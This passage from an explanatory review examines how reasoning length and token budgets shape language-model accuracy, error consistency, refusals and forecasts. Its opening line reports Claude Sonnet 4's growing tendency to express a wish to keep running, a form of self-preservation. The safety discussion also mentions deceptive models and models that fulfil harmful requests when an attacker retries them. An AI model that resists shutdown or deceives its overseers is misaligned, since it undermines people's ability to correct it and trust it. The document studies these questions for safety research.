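The word "default" now has two opposite meanings. In Chen and Krajbich's account, the default is where a decision starts, and its influence fades with time, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' account it is where a decision tends to end up, and its influence grows. Someone who picks a meaning after seeing the results can explain a change in either direction, including Claude Sonnet 4's growing tendency to express a wish to keep running.

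The most common answer before reasoning does not predict which answer is stable. Honest answers were already the majority and became more common with reasoning, while GPT-4o contributed in 96% of its direct answers but only a third of its answers after reasoning. An option's moral appeal does not predict stability either, since honesty and contributing are both prosocial.

In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) registered three predictions before testing 1,501 people. They expected time pressure to make people favour equal payoffs more, care less about the total payoff, and become more averse to practices such as selling kidneys. The first two predictions held, but time pressure had no effect on aversion to such practices. Persson and Tinghög had thought gut feelings would drive that aversion, so an option that seems intuitive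 need not be the one people choose in a hurry.

An experimenter could estimate the two switching probabilities from the first 16 sentences of many language-model traces and use them to predict the answers after 64. A stronger test would start half of the runs with an opening that favours honesty and the other half with one that favours dishonesty, then let the model continue by itself. With the switching probabilities in the example, 90% of the first group and 52% of the second would be honest after 16 sentences, and 84% and 82% after 64. If the groups converge on the level the experimenter predicted, the model has a stable default. If they stay apart, the opening determined the answer and the model has no such default.

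## What reasoning length predicts

A developer might use reasoning length to predict which answers to distrust, how a larger thinking budget will change a model's average behaviour, or whether a larger budget will change the answer to a particular request. Evidence that it predicts one of these is often poor evidence that it predicts the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The length a model chooses predicts its behaviour across questions | Lengths and outcomes for many questions, with predictions tested on new questions; nobody has to change the length |
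| An imposed budget predicts the average change | The same questions at several budgets set by the experimenter, counting every run, including unfinished ones |
| A budget predicts the outcome for one question | Many runs of each question at each budget, and forecasts that do better than the average rate at that budget |

A larger reasoning budget can improve accuracy even when longer traces are less often right. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a version that reasons more briefly. Both solved more hard problems as their budgets grew to 32,000 tokens, but on most benchmarks with room for improvement, longer traces were less often right, partly because hard problems lead to long traces. According to the paper, a larger budget helps because it lets long traces finish.

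Knowing the average effect also doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular answer will be correct. Suppose a larger budget raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. Someone who knows this can predict the score on 1,000 similar questions to within about 3 points. But if they know nothing else, their best guess for each question is that the model will answer correctly, and that guess will be wrong about 35% of the time.

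### Whether errors become less consistent

A model that gets a question wrong might give the same wrong answer on every run or a different answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between these errors changes with reasoning length. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

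Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one in 30% of runs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average squared error is 0.7. The average score is 0.3, which is 0.7 below a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.7², or 0.49. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, 0.21 / 0.7, or 30%. For a set of such questions, error-incoherence equals the chance that a second run would correct a mistake made in the first. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of the measure, but two other versions gave similar results.

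The researchers collected at least 30 runs per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now old models. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. When the researchers grouped questions by average reasoning trace length, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer traces.

Those groups also contained harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each science question at the median length, and the runs on each programming task at the median number of actions. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar average accuracy. At equal accuracy, higher error-incoherence means that the mistakes were spread over more questions or over more different wrong answers.

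Model size predicted error-incoherence less well than trace length did. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved on both.

Imposing a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect from naturally longer reasoning. On the science questions, it raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between naturally short and long runs was much larger.

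A simple diffusion model can produce both the pattern across questions and the effect of a larger budget. Suppose the evidence favours the wrong answer on 16% of questions, with s = 1 and bounds at 10. With a drift of size 0.2, decisions take 48 units of time on average and error-incoherence is 10%, because most errors come from the questions where the evidence favours the wrong answer. With a drift of size 0.05, decisions take 92 units and error-incoherence is 57%. Moving the bounds out to 20 lowers error-incoherence to 0.2% and 44% respectively. However, this version of the model cannot explain the difference between short and long runs on the same question unless the drift also varies between runs.

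### Inconsistent errors and safety

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. By this measure, a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same output is perfectly "coherent". RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew in most of the experiments on model size, but does not dispute the results on reasoning length.

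Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a model with very little bias would still be safer, because any unintended goal would vary between runs. He added that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. Another co-author conceded in the discussion of the post that the word "coherence" had confused readers. The researchers now use "error-incoherence" in the paper and have also revised their blog post.

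Whether an inconsistent model is safer than a consistent one depends on whether an attacker or the developer can rerun requests. Suppose two models each fulfil 10% of harmful requests. The first has a 10% chance of fulfilling any request on any run, which gives an error-incoherence of 90%. The second always fulfils the same tenth of requests, which gives zero. Someone who tries every request ten times will get help with 65% of them from the first model and 10% from the second. But a developer could block nearly all of the first model's mistakes by taking a majority vote over several runs, which would not help with the second. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduces variance without changing bias. They point out that this is often impractical for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

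*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* challenges the comparison of short and long runs on the same question. A long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. This weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent, but a developer can still use an unusually long trace as a sign that another run might give a different answer.

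### Right, wrong or cut off

A run with a token cap can end with a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) analyzes language models with the *competing-risks* framework, which medical statisticians use when patients can die of several causes or still be alive when a study ends. An unfinished run is *censored*, meaning its eventual length and outcome are unknown.

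Let h₁(t) be the rate at which runs still going at token t finish with a right answer, and h₂(t) the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. The share still unfinished at token t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ (h₁(u) + h₂(u)) du)

and the share that has finished with a right answer is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du

F₂(t), the share that has finished with a wrong answer, has the same form with h₂. The correct, wrong and unfinished shares add up to one. Accuracy among finished runs is F₁/(F₁ + F₂).

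In this invented example, a model makes 100 runs, and the experimenter counts the outcomes at two caps.

| Cap | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 40 | 2 | 58 | 95% |
| 4,000 tokens | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83% |

The larger cap produces 35 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. If only finished runs are counted, accuracy falls by 12 points, even though the model answers almost twice as many questions correctly. Counting unfinished runs as wrong can also mislead, since Zavidnyi and colleagues found that in many of them the model gave the right answer when asked for an answer.

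Jiang, Fang and Yu ran ten models ten times on each of 2,787 competition mathematics questions, capping each run at 4,096 tokens. On the held-out questions, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 97.7% of the runs it finished and Gemma4-31B in 97.6%. Across all runs, accuracy was 88.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and 97.3% for Gemma4-31B, because Qwen3.5-9B hit the cap on nearly 10% of its runs. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode, so the cap applied to step-by-step answers, not full reasoning traces.

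In all ten models, the rate at which runs ended with a correct answer rose early and then fell. In several, the rate for wrong answers eventually exceeded it, so a run that finished after that point was more likely to be wrong than right. Letting the remaining runs continue still added correct answers, because those runs had not yet produced an answer, so this pattern does not mean the model should have stopped sooner.

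The same framework could treat refusal and compliance as the two ways a run can finish. If a model refuses after short traces and complies after long ones, a tight cap on reasoning length will mostly cut off runs that would have complied, and the model will look more cautious in the finished runs than it is.

### When late answers do not count

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied how a deadline affects the value of reasoning. In their simulated laboratory, a model had to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejected the sample if the answer came too late. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting either scored 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing the sample. The model's answer therefore changed the result only if it was "accept" and arrived in time.

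Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 0.123 more points per decision with thinking than without it when it had 60 seconds to answer, but only 0.005 more when it had 2.1 seconds. To find out which answers the deadline removed, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one answer with thinking and one without for each of 1,200 new decisions, then applied the deadline to the recorded arrival times.

Only 45% of the thinking answers would have arrived within 2.1 seconds. Those answers were worth an average of 0.051 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones were worth 0.251. Multiplying the share on time by the average value of all the answers predicts a gain of 0.073 points per decision, but the answers that met the deadline delivered only 0.023. When every answer is valid, as here, the overestimate is

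t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on time)

where t is the share of answers on time and v is the average value of each group. Here it equals 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.200, or about 0.050. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the predicted gain to 0.047, still twice what the model delivered.

Of the answers produced with thinking enabled that arrived on time, 96% used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline. Answers with longer natural reasoning were more valuable here, whereas on mathematics benchmarks they are usually worse. Barazandeh and colleagues cannot tell how much of this value came from the thinking and how much from the kinds of decisions that prompted it.

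A repeat with 300 new decisions again showed an overestimate but did not confirm that Haiku did better without thinking at this deadline. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the researchers detected neither a clear benefit from thinking nor a deadline effect. If the system instead accepted the sample when an answer was late, the same calculation underestimated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

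A guard model could have this problem if the system blocked every message the guard had not judged in time. A late verdict of "harmful" would not change the outcome, but a late verdict of "safe" would come after the system had already blocked a harmless message, so the longer reasoning would not prevent the false alarm. Measuring the guard's accuracy and speed separately would not show how often this happened.

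### How little length reveals about one answer

In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to tell right answers from wrong ones by trace length alone. They trained classifiers for five reasoning models on four benchmarks, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Questions | Range of classifier accuracy across the five models |
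|---|---|
| Programming | 76–85% |
| Competition mathematics | 67–77% |
| Graduate-level science | 61–70% |
| General knowledge | 55–64% |

A classifier that also used the structure of the trace, such as where the model backtracked or checked its work, did 5.6 points better on average. The right and wrong answers could come from different questions, so length may have worked mainly by identifying hard questions.

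Even 70% accuracy on such a balanced test would have limited practical use. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a classifier correctly labels 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 270 of the 900 right ones, so only 21% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

One model can also produce very different traces for the same question. Jiang, Fang and Yu asked Qwen3-8B for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One run found it in 1,478 tokens. Another got a remainder wrong, ruled out 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing primes when it reached the token cap.

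Successful traces can also differ in how they reason. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) turned traces on logic puzzles into graphs showing which claims led to which. In two of these traces, a large Qwen3 model solved the same puzzle, once fairly directly and once after a lot of wandering. Across the solved puzzles, a trace's focus had almost no correlation with its length (−0.05), but longer traces did contain more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution (0.53).

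Forecasts for new questions improve when they use the question's content. Jiang, Fang and Yu predicted whether each run would be finished and correct, finished and incorrect, or still going at every point up to the cap. They scored these forecasts by average squared error, so lower is better. A model that ignored the question's content and kept the finishing rates constant scored 0.0996. Letting the rates change with reasoning length lowered the error to 0.0973, using the question's content instead lowered it to 0.0939, and doing both lowered it to 0.0910.

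Even the best of these models did not account for large differences between questions. With a cap of 512 tokens, it predicted that ten runs would produce at least one right answer 90% of the time, but the actual rate was 51%. If some questions are almost always answered correctly and others almost never are, more attempts help much less than the average success rate suggests. A further correction for these differences lowered the forecast to 52%.

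### Forecasting long budgets from short ones

A theory has predictive power if it can forecast a model's behaviour at untested token budgets. An experimenter could run a model many times on each request at budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, fit the theory to the results, and publish forecasts for 8,000 and 16,000 tokens before testing those budgets. The forecasts should cover accuracy, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and abstentions on answerable and unanswerable questions. Each model needs its own fit because training can change how the budget affects its behaviour.

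The experimenter would compare the theory's forecast with two simpler ones. A *flat line* keeps each rate at its value for the largest short budget. A *smooth curve*, such as a logistic curve, extends the trend without explaining it. The experimenter would compare the forecasts' errors for the average rates and, separately, for individual requests. If the theory does no better than the smooth curve, its account of drift and bounds has not improved the forecast.

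The diffusion model can forecast a recovery in refusals of harmful requests that a simple curve would miss. In the earlier example with a lean towards refusal, the refusal rates at time 4 are enough to calculate the lean and the drift. By time 20, refusals have fallen to 81% for harmful requests and 50% for harmless ones. A flat line from there would forecast the same rates at time 400, and a curve that can only fall would forecast even fewer refusals of harmful requests. The diffusion model forecasts 98% for harmful requests and 3% for harmless ones. If the refusal rate for harmful requests did not recover, this version of the theory would be wrong.

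Two recent studies come close to this test, but both forecast task performance. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) uses scores from the first 60% of a computing budget, or the first 8 hours of work, to forecast scores at up to the full budget or 12 hours. A flat line had an average error of 3.10 points, and fitting a separate logistic curve to each model reduced it to 2.52. The paper's own method, which also uses measures of the models' capabilities, had an error of 2.31. Adding those measures thus reduced the error by 0.21 points, compared with 0.58 for replacing the flat line with curves. The forecasts extend only a short way beyond the data.

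Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, looked further ahead. They forecast how many olympiad proofs four models would complete in up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens. The simplest forecast treats every block as a fresh chance. If q is the chance of success in one block, the chance after K blocks is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

Their alternative separates finding a strategy from carrying it out. If α is the chance of finding a strategy in any block, and ε(n) is the chance of completing the proof within n blocks of finding it, the chance of success becomes

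Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

Two models that do equally well in one block can do very differently over eight. Suppose one has a 10% chance of finding a strategy in each block and always completes the proof in that same block. The other has a 20% chance, but completes only half of its proofs in the same block and the rest in the next. Both succeed 10% of the time in one block, but after eight blocks the first succeeds 57% of the time and the second 81%.

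Hasan and colleagues estimated ε by giving the models a correct strategy of at most 25 words and letting them work for up to eight blocks. Using this estimate reduced the forecast error for Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.2 to 2.9 solved attempts out of 171. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.4, and for GPT-5.5 the simplest forecast had a smaller error, 2.4 compared with 3.7. The method still depends on long runs, because the runs with a strategy also used long budgets. Neither formula can predict inverse scaling, because both assume that the chance of success stays level or rises with each block.

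No one appears to have run the full test on refusals and abstentions. Ri and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues all measured these decisions at several budgets, but they described the results rather than using the shorter budgets to forecast the longer ones. Wu and colleagues' budgets range from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which is wide enough to try this on existing data. Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmful requests would be a poor first case, however, because they stayed near 70% throughout, and it would be very hard to improve on a prediction of no change.
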